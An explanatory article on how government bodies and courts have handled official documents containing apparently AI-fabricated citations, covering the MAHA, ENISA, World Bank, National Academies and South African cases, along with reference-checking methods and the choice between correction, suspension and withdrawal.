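# Correcting and withdrawing official documents that contain AI fabrications

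## AI fabrications in official documents and the ways of correcting them

An AI fabrication is a source, quotation or fact that an AI tool has invented but that looks real. Since 2025, government bodies and courts in several countries have published documents that appear to contain such fabrications. Some replaced the faulty references with valid ones, others withdrew the whole document, and in at least one case a judge intervened.

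CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026), an article from a Stanford University research centre, covers three of the main cases: the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, the threat reports of the European cybersecurity agency ENISA, and South Africa's draft national AI policy. The others are reports that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for governments in Australia and Canada, two rulings that US federal judges withdrew in 2025, and the notices in which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set new terms for teen pregnancy prevention grants in June 2026. The people responsible admitted using AI in some of these cases, but in others its use is only suspected.

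### How a model produces a reference to nothing

A language model writes text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and adding one. References are easy to produce this way because they have a regular form, with surnames, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers. If the topic is childhood asthma, the likely words include the names of asthma researchers, the journals they publish in and the sort of title they write. The parts fit together, but the model does not check the result against a library catalogue. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) quotes the psychologist Steven Piantadosi as saying of language models, "All they do is match statistical pattern in text." The AI researcher Oren Etzioni added that a model is especially prone to invent a reference when the user asks it to support a specific point. People who write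 policy documents often make such requests because they already have a claim and want a footnote for it.

AI-fabricated references vary in how much of their content is real. In a *Nature* feature excerpted by Longreads (2026), Joe Shockman of Grounded AI describes "Frankenstein" citations, which combine fragments of several genuine publications. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science has seen published references in which every component is made up. Models also invent DOIs, the permanent codes that link to articles online, and sometimes attach them to otherwise correct references.

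Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, traces almost all the fabrications in recent research papers to general-purpose chatbots that compose references without looking anything up. Someone still has to paste them into the paper, and Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied ready-made reference records into their papers without checking them.

### Kinds of fabrication

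A citation can be faulty in three ways. In an invented example, a transport ministry reports that night buses raise youth employment, and a footnote cites a 2019 article by Harlow and Meade. If nobody wrote that article, the footnote is a *fabricated citation*, a reference to a work that does not exist. If Harlow and Meade wrote it for a different journal from the one listed, the footnote is a *misattributed citation*, a reference to a real work or author with wrong details. If the article exists as described but deals only with ticket prices, the footnote is an *unsupported citation*, a reference to a real work that does not back the claim. Frankenstein citations count as fabricated even when the author's name is genuine, because the cited work does not exist. Librarians often call fabricated citations "ghost references", the term used in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay,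 2025).

The three kinds of citation error differ a good deal in how hard they are to catch. A catalogue search exposes a fabricated citation within minutes, and a little more searching usually turns up the work behind a misattributed one. An unsupported citation can be caught only by reading the source.

Fabrications can occur in quotations, party names and statistics as well as in citations. A ruling may quote a sentence that does not appear in the judgment it cites, or name as a party an organisation unrelated to the lawsuit. A report may give a percentage that no one measured. If that percentage has no footnote, a checker has no source to look up and must find out independently whether it is true.

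### Official documents and the scale of remedies

An official document, for these purposes, is one that a public body or a court issues in its own name, whoever drafted it. The four types in the cases above differ in legal force:

- A *report* informs. Nobody has to obey it, though officials may build binding rules on it later.
- A *draft policy* binds nobody either. A government publishes it for comment and can still change every line.
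- A *funding notice* invites applications for public money and sets the conditions, so a faulty one can cost people their funding. In June 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Hennepin County v. HHS*, HHS announced its new notices and cancelled most of the programme's ongoing grants within 72 hours.
- A *ruling* binds the parties as soon as the court issues it, and lawyers and other judges can cite it, so an invented passage may travel into later cases.

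The remedies run from a changed footnote to the end of the document's legal effect.

| Remedy | What happens | Effect on the document |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The issuing body changes the faulty passages and leaves the rest | It stands |
| Replacement | The issuing body puts a new version of the whole document in place of the old one | The new version takes over |
| Suspension | The issuing body or a court halts the document's effect during a review or lawsuit | It may come back into effect |
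| Withdrawal | The issuing body decides that the document no longer stands | It ends, though the text may stay readable |
| Vacatur | A court cancels a ruling or an agency action | It loses its legal effect |

The issuing body can publish a *correction notice*, a dated statement of what was wrong and what it changed. It can also make a *silent correction*, changing the text without telling anyone, so two readers can have different versions of the same report without knowing it.

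Whether an official document is corrected or replaced, the new version may contain a *replacement citation*, a real source substituted for a fabricated one while the claim stays the same. This can fix the problem if the claim was true and only the citation was bad. But the claim was written without evidence, and someone then looked for a source that agreed with it. That source may not reflect the research as a whole, and a reader who sees only the new footnote has no reason to check.

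The HHS notices are an example of suspension. HealthDay (2026) reported on September 2 that District Judge Christopher Cooper had blocked the grant changes with a preliminary injunction, an order that pauses a measure while the lawsuit continues. Unlike vacatur, a preliminary injunction does not cancel the notices permanently.

Withdrawal is the nearest official counterpart to a journal's *retraction*, the formal notice that a published article is unreliable. The order of the scale is only a rough guide to how serious a remedy's consequences are. Vacatur does not apply to a consultant's report, which has no legal effect to cancel. Correcting one paragraph of a ruling can change who wins the case, whereas withdrawing a draft policy may cause a government only some embarrassment and a few months' delay.

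### How common fabricated references are

The best count comes from medicine. On May 7, 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. It covered about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research. The papers contained some 126 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists.

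CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team's software looked up each of the 97.1 million references by its identifier and compared the record with the details in the citing paper, scoring how similar the two texts were. A series of filters then removed false alarms from the mismatches. AI did part of this filtering by separating fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, they classed it as a reference error, which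 is close to a misattributed citation.

An audit described in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 was affected, but by 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for early 2026 (the audit's last seven weeks) it was one in 277. The "twelvefold" rise in the headlines refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, but in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, each fitted to the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time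 of the audit.

These numbers are still small, at about one reference in 24,000, but they are probably too low. The software's precision was 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven may be real, but the team did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. The count also excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found far more by checking 111 million references in PubMed Central and three collections of preprints and working papers. From the rise over the level before language models, Yin conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone.

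Neither study covers government documents, and the rates do not apply to them because official reports cite laws, web pages and other agencies' reports, few of which have a PubMed identifier. The trend does apply, as does the description of the fabricated references, which are correctly formatted and on topic, with plausible dates and real researchers' names.

### What current models do

On November 28, 2026, Retraction Watch said in the headline of its *Weekend reads* (2026) that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The headline is most likely based on *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which appeared on November 2. The two Stanford researchers tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

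One of the 50 is from the early days of ChatGPT. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had the chatbot write short literature reviews and then tried to find every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55% of the citations were fabricated. Six earlier studies had together found a similar rate, 51% of 732 citations. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare. They class the finding as "expired", and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing frontier models "at or approaching zero".

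The assumption that a chatbot invents half its references is three years out of date, but fabrication is still a problem for government offices. A finding counts as "expired" when its fitted effect has fallen to a fifth of the original or less. It can expire while the effect stays strong in individual models, and some models in the test do still fabricate citations. Invention on niche subjects has only weakened, and plenty of official writing is about niche subjects. Long reports are also more likely to contain fabrications. If a model fabricated one reference in 200, a report with 400 footnotes would have two fabricated citations on average.

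Web search helps models find real works, but it can also lead them to treat fabricated ones as real. In 2025, Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate a paper that did not exist. It replied that the paper was real and pointed to a web page from another journal that had cited the same nonexistent paper. The paid version only sometimes spotted the fake. Any published fabrication left uncorrected online can mislead a later search in this way, which is one practical reason to correct official documents visibly.

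Some research tools never let the model write a reference. In the design that Tay describes, each passage in a curated database has a code, and the model writes only the code. Ordinary software then checks that the code exists and replaces it with the stored reference. This almost eliminates fabricated citations but not unsupported ones, because the model can still misstate what the passage says. As such tools spread, a larger share of the errors in official documents should be ones that people can find only by reading the cited sources.

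### A false source is not proof of AI

A checker can show that a source is false with the reference and some good catalogues, but showing that AI produced it takes evidence of how the document was written, such as a chat log, a drafting history, an admission, or a trace left by the software. News reports often conflate the two. In the HHS case, Judge Cooper wrote that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is an inference from a pattern, not a finding that anyone at HHS used AI. Techdirt nonetheless headlined its story *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*.

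The inference is reasonable, but people were citing nonexistent works long before chatbots. Tay traced one such reference, with 43 citations in Google Scholar, to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but cautions that these papers were of such poor quality that their dates may also be wrong. Nonexistent references can come from typing errors, copying other papers' reference lists or confusing two similar articles. Paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, are another source. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes, but could not determine the cause in their own data. Topaz told Fortune (2026) only that it is "very reasonable" to see AI as highly associated with the fakes.

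If the audit's 2023 rate of about 4 per 10,000 papers is the normal background rate, about 93% of the fabricated references in early 2026 are in excess of it. AI is the obvious explanation for most of that excess, though paper mills and changes in which journals the archive covers may account for part of it. But a figure for a whole literature can't establish where a particular footnote in a report came from. A single garbled reference is weak evidence of AI use. The evidence is much stronger when a report contains half a dozen polished fabrications, each crediting a real expert with a title that suits the argument perfectly.

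Direct traces of AI use are rare. The best-known is "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT users have seen in its output. According to CISAC, *The Washington Post* found it in dozens of the MAHA report's footnotes. The string is good evidence that those footnotes passed through ChatGPT, but it does not show that ChatGPT invented any particular study, because the program also gives links to real pages. Where there are no such traces, the people who wrote the document hold the evidence, and they have little to gain from releasing it. When reporters asked the White House press secretary whether AI had played a part in the MAHA report, they were told to ask HHS, which did not reply to Tuquero.

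An issuing body can correct a document without establishing whether a person or an AI made up a study it cites, because a study that does not exist supports nothing in either case. The answer does matter when deciding how much of the document to check. A clerk's slip may affect one footnote, but if a chatbot drafted a chapter, every quotation, figure and summary in it is open to doubt.

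## Checking an allegation and finding how far the errors go

An allegation of AI fabrication usually starts with a reader who looked up a source and could not find it. That reader has checked only a few references and has never seen the drafts. The issuing body has to establish whether the reader is right, and then whether the same thing happened elsewhere in the document. Before anyone edits the file, the issuing body should save a copy of the version the complaint refers to, so that it can later work out which passages changed.

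### Four questions for each reference

1. *Does the work exist?* The checker searches library catalogues for the title and looks at the journal's own table of contents for that volume. For a web page, the checker opens the link. A dead link is ambiguous because websites get reorganised, so the next step is to search the site for the title and look for a saved copy in a web archive. A mention in someone else's paper proves nothing, since other writers may have copied the same false reference.
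2. *Are the details right?* The checker compares author, title, journal, year and pages with the publisher's record, first names included. If they don't match, the checker notes which real work the writer seems to have meant.
3. *Does the work support the claim?* Someone has to read the source and write down the page that backs the sentence. A colleague should do this, because the person who wrote the sentence already believes it.
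4. *What rests on it?* The checker marks every place where the document uses the claim, including the summary, charts and recommendations, and asks whether each would stand if the source were gone.

The first three questions identify the kind of faulty citation, and the fourth shows how much damage it does. In the hypothetical transport report, the ministry cites a fabricated article by Harlow and Meade on night buses and youth employment. If the ministry mentions the article only once, in an aside, deleting a sentence repairs the report. But if the ministry multiplied the article's employment effect by the number of young people in the region to get 4,000 jobs, and put that figure in the minister's foreword, the calculation and the foreword have to be removed too.

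The first two questions take relatively little time to answer. If each reference takes five minutes, one person could check 492 footnotes in about 41 hours. Reading the sources at twenty minutes each would take 164 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Software can do much of the work of checking that sources exist, as it did in the *Lancet* audit that Retraction Watch reported on. A person still has to confirm each failed match, and many of the sources official reports cite are harder to match automatically than journal articles.

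### ENISA's two threat reports

ENISA publishes a yearly survey of cyber threats to the EU. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and has 492 footnotes, many of them bare web links. It came out on October 1, 2025, the same day as MLex's *Ransomware, AI tools, hacktivism notable among EU cyber concerns, ENISA says* (2025). ENISA (2025) published a shorter study of threats to public administration on November 6.

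Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found the errors. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which retells a *Der Spiegel* story, many passages seemed inconclusive to them, and many of the cited links did not work when they clicked on them. In one of the two reports, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, a professor at the university. A journalist who posts as hatr and interviewed the researchers wrote on January 8, 2026 that five percent of the links in the 2025 threat survey led to a 404 ("page not found") error. That is close to 26 in 492, so the count probably came from clicking links. If so, 26 is a minimum, because a working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim.

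The sign of AI use was a link to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group; dead links alone would not have pointed to AI. The address contained "APT29", a name that other companies use for the group. Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard and has published a guide to its own naming system. A language model producing a likely-looking address could easily use "APT29", but someone copying the address from a Microsoft page would be unlikely to end up with that name.

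ENISA accepted responsibility for "deficiencies", spoke of human error, and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, a secondhand account of the *Spiegel* story, adds that ENISA said the AI accidentally altered links during this editing and that the content remained valid. ENISA therefore admitted using AI, but it did not admit that the AI had invented sources, although heise online's introduction describes the admission that way.

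If the AI garbled the address of a real page, the citation is misattributed and restoring the original link fixes it, but if the AI made up the page, the citation is fabricated and the claim may have no support. The odd Microsoft link fits either account, since a model can put the wrong name into an address while rewriting a footnote. ENISA's explanation is easy to test, because if it is right, the draft from before the AI edit should contain 26 working links. Publishing the old and new addresses side by side would have settled the question.

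The fourth question also applies to ENISA's claim that the content was valid. The report's main percentages, such as phishing in about 60% of observed intrusions, come from the agency's own collection of incidents, so a dead link in a footnote does not directly undermine them. Other statements depend on outside sources, such as the executive summary's statement that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. There is no sign that this claim's source was among the 26, but it shows that an important claim can depend on one reference. ENISA's explanation also raises another problem, because an AI edit that can alter a link can also alter a number, and a wrong number does not produce an error page as a dead link does. A proper review would also have compared the figures and quotations in the edited text with those in the earlier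 draft.

It is hard to tell from the revised report what ENISA changed. A log on the last page has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, both reading "References edited". The December entry means that ENISA had begun changing references before hatr's post in January. The log gives no footnote numbers or reasons, so it is not a full change log, and neither it nor the methodology mentions the AI editing. Every page still carries the date October 2025. The report still has 492 footnotes, which suggests that ENISA repaired or replaced the faulty ones rather than cutting them. CISAC says the revision corrected "some links", so it is unclear whether all 26 are now right. ENISA's revision notice for the public administration report, posted on January 9, 2026, mentions only "some broken links and typos".

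ENISA changed its procedures in April, when it adopted an AI policy (ENISA, 2026). A person must now verify every public report before publication, including its references and footnotes, and staff must always acknowledge the use of AI. The rules also apply to contractors. Staff may still use AI to edit public documents, which ENISA blamed for the bad links, but they must validate the output and may not copy it in directly.

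### Why a sample is not enough

An office that has just confirmed one false reference may be tempted to spot-check a few others and stop if they look fine. The ENISA figures show how unreliable that is. Suppose a checker picks 20 of the 492 footnotes at random. The first has a 466 in 492 chance of being sound. If it is, 465 of the remaining 491 are sound, and so on. The chance that all 20 are sound is

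$$\frac{466}{492}\times\frac{465}{491}\times\cdots\times\frac{447}{473}\approx 0.33$$

About one time in three, the checker would find nothing wrong with a report that has 26 faulty footnotes. It takes 53 checks to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

| Footnotes checked | Chance of finding none of the 26 | Faulty footnotes found, on average | Faulty footnotes left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
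| 10 | 58% | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 33% | 1.1 | 24.9 |
| 53 | 5% | 2.8 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 5.3 | 20.7 |
| 492 | 0% | 26 | 0 |

The last column shows the main objection to sampling. Checking 53 footnotes is usually enough to discover that the report has a problem, but it leaves about 23 of the 26 bad footnotes undetected. An office that has already confirmed a false reference doesn't need a sample to tell whether there is a problem.

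These odds also assume that the checker recognises every faulty footnote in the sample. If a quick look would expose only half of the 26, because the rest cite real works that don't support the claim, a sample of 20 has a 58% chance of appearing clean. Sampling is also less likely to find errors when there are fewer of them. To have a 95% chance of catching a single fabricated footnote among 492, someone would have to check 468 of them, so checking them all would take little more work. A clean sample doesn't show that there are few errors, either. A report with 67 faulty footnotes out of 492 would still pass a random check of 20 about one time in twenty.

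One false reference also makes others more likely. In the *Lancet* audit, the 2,810 affected papers contained 1,236 fabricated references beyond the first in each. Papers in the audit had an average of about 39 references that the software could look up. If the affected papers also averaged 39, around one in 86 of their other references was fabricated, compared with about one in 24,000 across the whole archive. Affected papers may well have more references than most, but even if they had three times as many, the rate would be about one in 260. A full check will often find little more, since most of the affected papers had only one or two fabrications, but the office can't know in advance whether a document has more.

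A false reference in a published report also means that nobody checked it properly. Whoever missed it probably handled the other references the same way, so the office no longer has grounds for trusting any of them.

The next step is to check other reports that the same team, contractor or AI tool may have produced, even if nobody has complained about them. ENISA had two affected reports within five weeks. If an office has thirty such reports, sampling around 50 references in each is a sensible way to decide which need a full review first. Reports with clean samples should still get a full review, but later.

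### The National Academies' report on retractions

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private bodies that advise the US government, so their reports are similar to official documents. In November 2026 they had to fully check a study of how journals should correct errors, *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record* (2026). They had scheduled its release for November 19 but paused it that day. Their project page listed publication as "temporarily paused" and the afternoon's launch webinar as postponed.

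Four days later, the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explained that some citations in the prepublication version gave authors the wrong first names. Staff then verified every citation and concluded that the faulty references pointed to legitimate publications that supported the text, and that the errors affected only "a limited number" of citations. The corrected report came out on November 24 at 11 a.m., and the Academies rescheduled the webinar for December 9.

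They also found out how the errors got in. Academies policy requires staff to verify all citations in such a report before publication, and staff had done a full fact check earlier in the year. Peer reviewers then asked for changes. Staff added new references while revising the report, and nobody ran a final verification on them. A fact check covers only the version checked, so references added afterwards are unverified. An office in the same position can compare its verified reference list with the published one and check the differences first. The Academies were still right to check the rest, because the explanation for the first errors might not have covered all of them.

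The pause lasted five days for a 138-page report, so a full citation check on a substantial document need not take months, at least for an institution with spare staff and a strong reason to hurry. The Academies also had the advantage of catching the problem at release. Some readers evidently had the earlier version, since Retraction Watch described the report as "re-released" and the Academies referred to an "initial release", but few can have relied on it yet.

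The reporting attributed to the journal *Science* makes the errors sound more serious. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli science news site Hayadan, says the delay occurred because *Science* found sources in the report that looked fabricated. The Academies wrote only that the inaccuracies "came to our attention" and did not say who raised them. In the terms used here, *Science* suspected fabricated citations, while the Academies found misattributed ones.

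Both accounts can be true. A reference with the wrong first names looks fabricated to anyone who searches for the author and finds no such person, and it takes a search by title to show that the work is real. The Academies had checked every citation, so their account of whether the works exist deserves more weight than a first impression. It would deserve still more if they had published the faulty references beside the corrected ones. Their statement doesn't give the number of errors, and readers need a copy of the prepublication version to see what changed.

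The Academies also did not explain where the wrong names came from. Many reference styles print only an author's initials, so full names have to come from another source. A database would normally supply the right name, but a language model asked to fill in "J." might well supply a common name that starts with J. That could plausibly explain the error, but so could a person's careless guess. The Academies neither confirmed nor denied that staff had used AI to prepare the references, so its use is suspected but not established.

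### What file traces and AI detectors can establish

The Academies ran an AI-detection tool on the body of the report and the passages linked to the faulty references. Such tools estimate from word choice and sentence patterns whether a language model wrote a passage, and this one flagged nothing. That is some evidence that people wrote the prose, but very little evidence about the references, because a reference is a string of names, titles and numbers with no prose style for a detector to measure. A member of staff could write a paragraph unaided and then ask a chatbot to supply or format its footnote, and the paragraph would pass.

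The value of a clean result depends on the tool's error rates, and the Academies gave neither the rates nor the tool's name. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector clears 95% of human-written passages but also misses 60% of AI passages that a person has edited. If a reviewer initially put the probability of AI use at 50%, a clean result would lower it only to about 39%. The same tool would wrongly flag 5% of human-written passages, or an average of ten in a 200-passage report written entirely by people. An official who treated those flags as proof would falsely accuse colleagues.

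Even with a perfect detector of AI-written text, the office would not know which citations to correct, since both models and people can write accurate or false references.

Traces left in the file are better evidence because they are specific. The "oaicite" strings in the MAHA report show a reviewer where to start. Unmarked footnotes still need checking, since anyone tidying the document would delete a string they noticed. A clue such as "APT29" in a Microsoft link is weaker than a software marker, but it gave the researchers and reporters good reason to question ENISA, whose answer established what the link alone could not.

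The best evidence is the drafting history, including the prompts and the AI's answers, because a reviewer can see in it which passages the AI worked on and what it changed. ENISA now requires staff and contractors to keep their prompts "where applicable", for instance when the agency will use the results. If the record is complete, the office can limit the most laborious work, comparing every figure and quotation with its source, to the passages the AI worked on. Without a record, the office has to rely on what the writers remember and are willing to admit, so it is safest to check the whole document.

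## Choosing between correction, suspension and withdrawal

Once the check has shown which references are false and which claims they supported, the issuing body has to decide whether to correct, suspend or withdraw the document. The choice depends on whether the conclusions rely on the false sources, whether the rest of the text can be trusted, whether the document has legal effect, and whether people have already acted or commented on it. The number of false references is a poor guide, because a single one may support the main figure.

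### Four tests

A reviewer can test whether a document's conclusions depend on false sources by deleting those sources, along with every claim that has no other support, and then rereading the conclusions. If they still follow, a correction may be enough. If a headline figure or a recommendation has lost its support, new footnotes aren't enough, and the issuing body has to rewrite that part or withdraw the whole document. Policy proposals are harder to test this way because many of them are choices. No study can prove that a country should have an AI ombudsperson, for example, so a government can keep that proposal after removing a false source, as long as it states its real reasons.

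An office that announces a correction implies that the text is now right, so it can't honestly announce one until it has checked the whole document. Suspension suits the period before the check is finished. The office takes the document out of use, or marks it as under review, and decides later whether to correct or withdraw it. If the office can never finish the check, for instance because the authors can't say where their figures came from, it should withdraw the document.

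A document's legal effect determines what kind of act can change or end it, and has little to do with how bad the errors are. An agency can edit an informational report in an afternoon. A ruling or a funding notice gives people rights and deadlines that posting a new PDF does not change, so the court or agency usually has to issue a formal order or notice. Delay also does more harm when people can lose money or rights during the review.

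Reliance means what people have already done with the document, such as quoting it, building a policy on it or sending in comments. Correcting a web page doesn't inform people who already read the old version. The more people have relied on the document, the more the issuing body has to do besides changing the text. It may have to write to known users, recheck later decisions or reopen a consultation.

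| What the issuing body knows | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The full check is complete, the errors are local, and the conclusions stand without the false sources | Correction |
| The check is still going on | Suspension |
| A main conclusion has lost its support, or nobody can establish which parts are sound | Withdrawal |

### The MAHA report

The MAHA Commission, led by US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released its report on childhood chronic disease on May 22, 2025. The report has 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*, and the commission presented it as "a clear, evidence-based foundation" for policy changes. A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, published by the Washington news site NOTUS, reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist.

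The reporters had checked the journals' tables of contents and written to the listed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, named as first author of a study on adolescent anxiety, replied that neither she nor her colleagues had written it. The lung specialist Harold Farber denied writing a study on asthma drugs. Two articles on drug advertising were not in the journals that had supposedly published them. Tuquero counted differently, listing four papers that did not exist and three real ones whose findings the report misstated.

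The report's misuse of real studies was harder to correct with new footnotes than its fabricated citations. To support a claim that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medication, the commission cited a review that compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician on that review, told NOTUS that the team had not included psychotherapy. For a claim about screens and children's sleep, the commission cited a study of college students and named the wrong journal. The reporters also found dozens of smaller errors, such as broken links and wrong issue numbers.

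Officials replaced all seven nonexistent sources with other studies or news articles. NOTUS compared versions and found that officials had edited or replaced at least 18 citations in all. The table covers the four fabrications that NOTUS described in its first story, along with two citations to real studies.

| Claim in the first version | First source | What officials changed | Does the new source support the claim? |
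|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents had anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms, with higher rates among girls | A fabricated study | They cited a 2024 report from KFF, a health policy organisation | Yes for the two overall rates, which KFF puts at 21% and 17% |
| Drug advertising leads parents to make inappropriate requests for antidepressants, and prescriptions to children rise | Two fabricated articles | They wrote that advertising "is believed to encourage" use of psychotropic drugs, and cited a 2006 study | Yes, though the data are from 1994 to 2001 and the link to advertising is the researchers' belief |
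| 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | A fabricated study | They dropped the figure, kept "evidence of overprescription" and cited a real study by Farber | Only for one Medicaid programme in Texas |
| Therapy works as well as medication or better | A real review that did not cover therapy | They cited an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers | No, because the overview covers adults |
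| School recess and physical education have declined since the 1970s | A real study with the wrong details | They corrected the title, year and journal | No, because the study compares the behaviour of children with and without daily recess |

In the recess footnote, officials turned a misattributed citation into an unsupported one. The asthma change is odder. Farber had already told the reporters that applying the Texas results to the whole country would take "a tremendous leap of faith", yet officials then cited that study for a general statement about asthma care. Tuquero describes the replacements as supporting the findings, but Cuijpers and Farber are better placed to judge what their research covers.

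At least four versions of the MAHA report appeared in eight days. By Tuesday, May 27, the White House had replaced the original and added notes inside five citations to explain what had changed. On Thursday, May 29, the day of the NOTUS story, officials posted more corrections between 10:15 a.m. and 3:28 p.m. They removed the earlier notes and kept editing into the night, partly to delete traces of chatbot use, according to *The Washington Post*.

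Georges Benjamin, then head of the American Public Health Association, told the *Post* that the report "should be junked" and that nobody could use it for policymaking, "because you can't believe what's in it". A reader who knows that some footnotes are invented, and that others misdescribe real studies, can't tell which of the remaining claims are sound. That is a good reason to stop using the report, but it doesn't show that every chapter is wrong, and some might have been usable after a full check.

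The tests point to suspension. The report had no legal effect, so officials could have taken it down without depriving anyone of a right. The commission planned to publish a strategy in August, so false claims could have passed into policy within three months. Several claims depended on the fabricated sources, since officials had to weaken or drop them. Above all, nobody could have checked the sources properly before the corrections went up. Reading 522 sources at twenty minutes each takes about 174 hours, and officials had posted the main batch by mid-afternoon on the day the story came out.

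### The World Bank report

*Nourishing Tomorrow*, which the World Bank published in March 2025, is about obesity and food systems in South Asia. Three of its four authors work at the Bank. Muhammad Azam, a sports scientist at Government College University Lahore, came across it in a WhatsApp group after another member noticed references to journals that Azam knew to be suspect.

Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* reports that 14 of the document's 148 references to academic articles were to papers that do not exist. The document also has 218 references to policy documents, news stories and other reports. The checkers tried 32 of these and could not find or verify at least 14. If they chose the 32 at random, which is not clear, the same rate across all 218 would mean about 95 unverifiable references. Some of those may be genuine documents that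 have moved to another web address, but the number is too high for an office to correct only the 14 fabricated academic references.

The Bank took the report down in December 2025, after Retraction Watch sent its evidence. It said it was removing the report for review and that the report "will be republished with a note clearly describing any corrections". This suspension was the right first step because the Bank did not know how far the errors went, and the report had no legal effect, so little depended on keeping it online.

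The repository page later described the report as withdrawn. The Bank has not explained the change, and it did not answer a question about how it reviews reports. Its reviewers may have found that the conclusions no longer held, or decided that correcting the report was not worth the work. Or the repository may use "withdrawn" for anything no longer available, and the review may still be open. The four authors did not explain the references either, so AI use is suspected but not established.

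People had downloaded the report only 133 times, but its figures reached a wider audience through the press. *Dawn*, a Pakistani newspaper, ran them as news, including a rise in overweight and obesity in Pakistan from 24% in 2000 to 56.3% in 2022. Figures of this kind usually come from large health datasets, so they may well be correct. But a *Dawn* reader who learns of the withdrawal can't tell whether the problem affects these figures. The Bank could have helped by listing the report's main statistics and saying which ones it had confirmed, even if it never republished the rest of the report.

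### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, on April 10, 2026. The public had until June 10 to comment, according to the government news agency SAnews' report *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The department proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI.

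For News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), reporters checked all 67 references in the draft policy and concluded that at least six were fictitious. One cited an *AI Policy Journal* that does not seem to exist. Others named real journals, and editors at two of these confirmed that they had published no such article. The six make up 9% of the list, but the share among academic sources is higher because the list also includes non-academic material, such as submissions to a government inquiry.

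The department was still reviewing the reference list when it at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that "do not affect the substance, integrity or policy direction" of the draft. Within two days, on April 26, the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations.

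A month later the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told Parliament that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Jordan-Dyani traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the fictitious ones had come from it.

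The Chilean explanation is incomplete because a Chilean document is unlikely to contain the five fabricated references that News24 printed. Four have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa". ChatGPT might have adapted Chilean references to a South African setting while editing or translating, but nobody has shown that it did. The department has admitted using AI to edit the draft, but the origin of the fabricated citations is still unproven.

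The dependence test gives a milder result for this draft than for the MAHA report. News24 did not trace any proposal to a fabricated article, and a government can choose to set up a regulator without relying on a journal article. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* that Malatsi told MPs much of the substance "had not been widely contested" before the story broke. That is weak evidence that the substance was sound, because the draft had been open for comment for only 16 of its 61 days.

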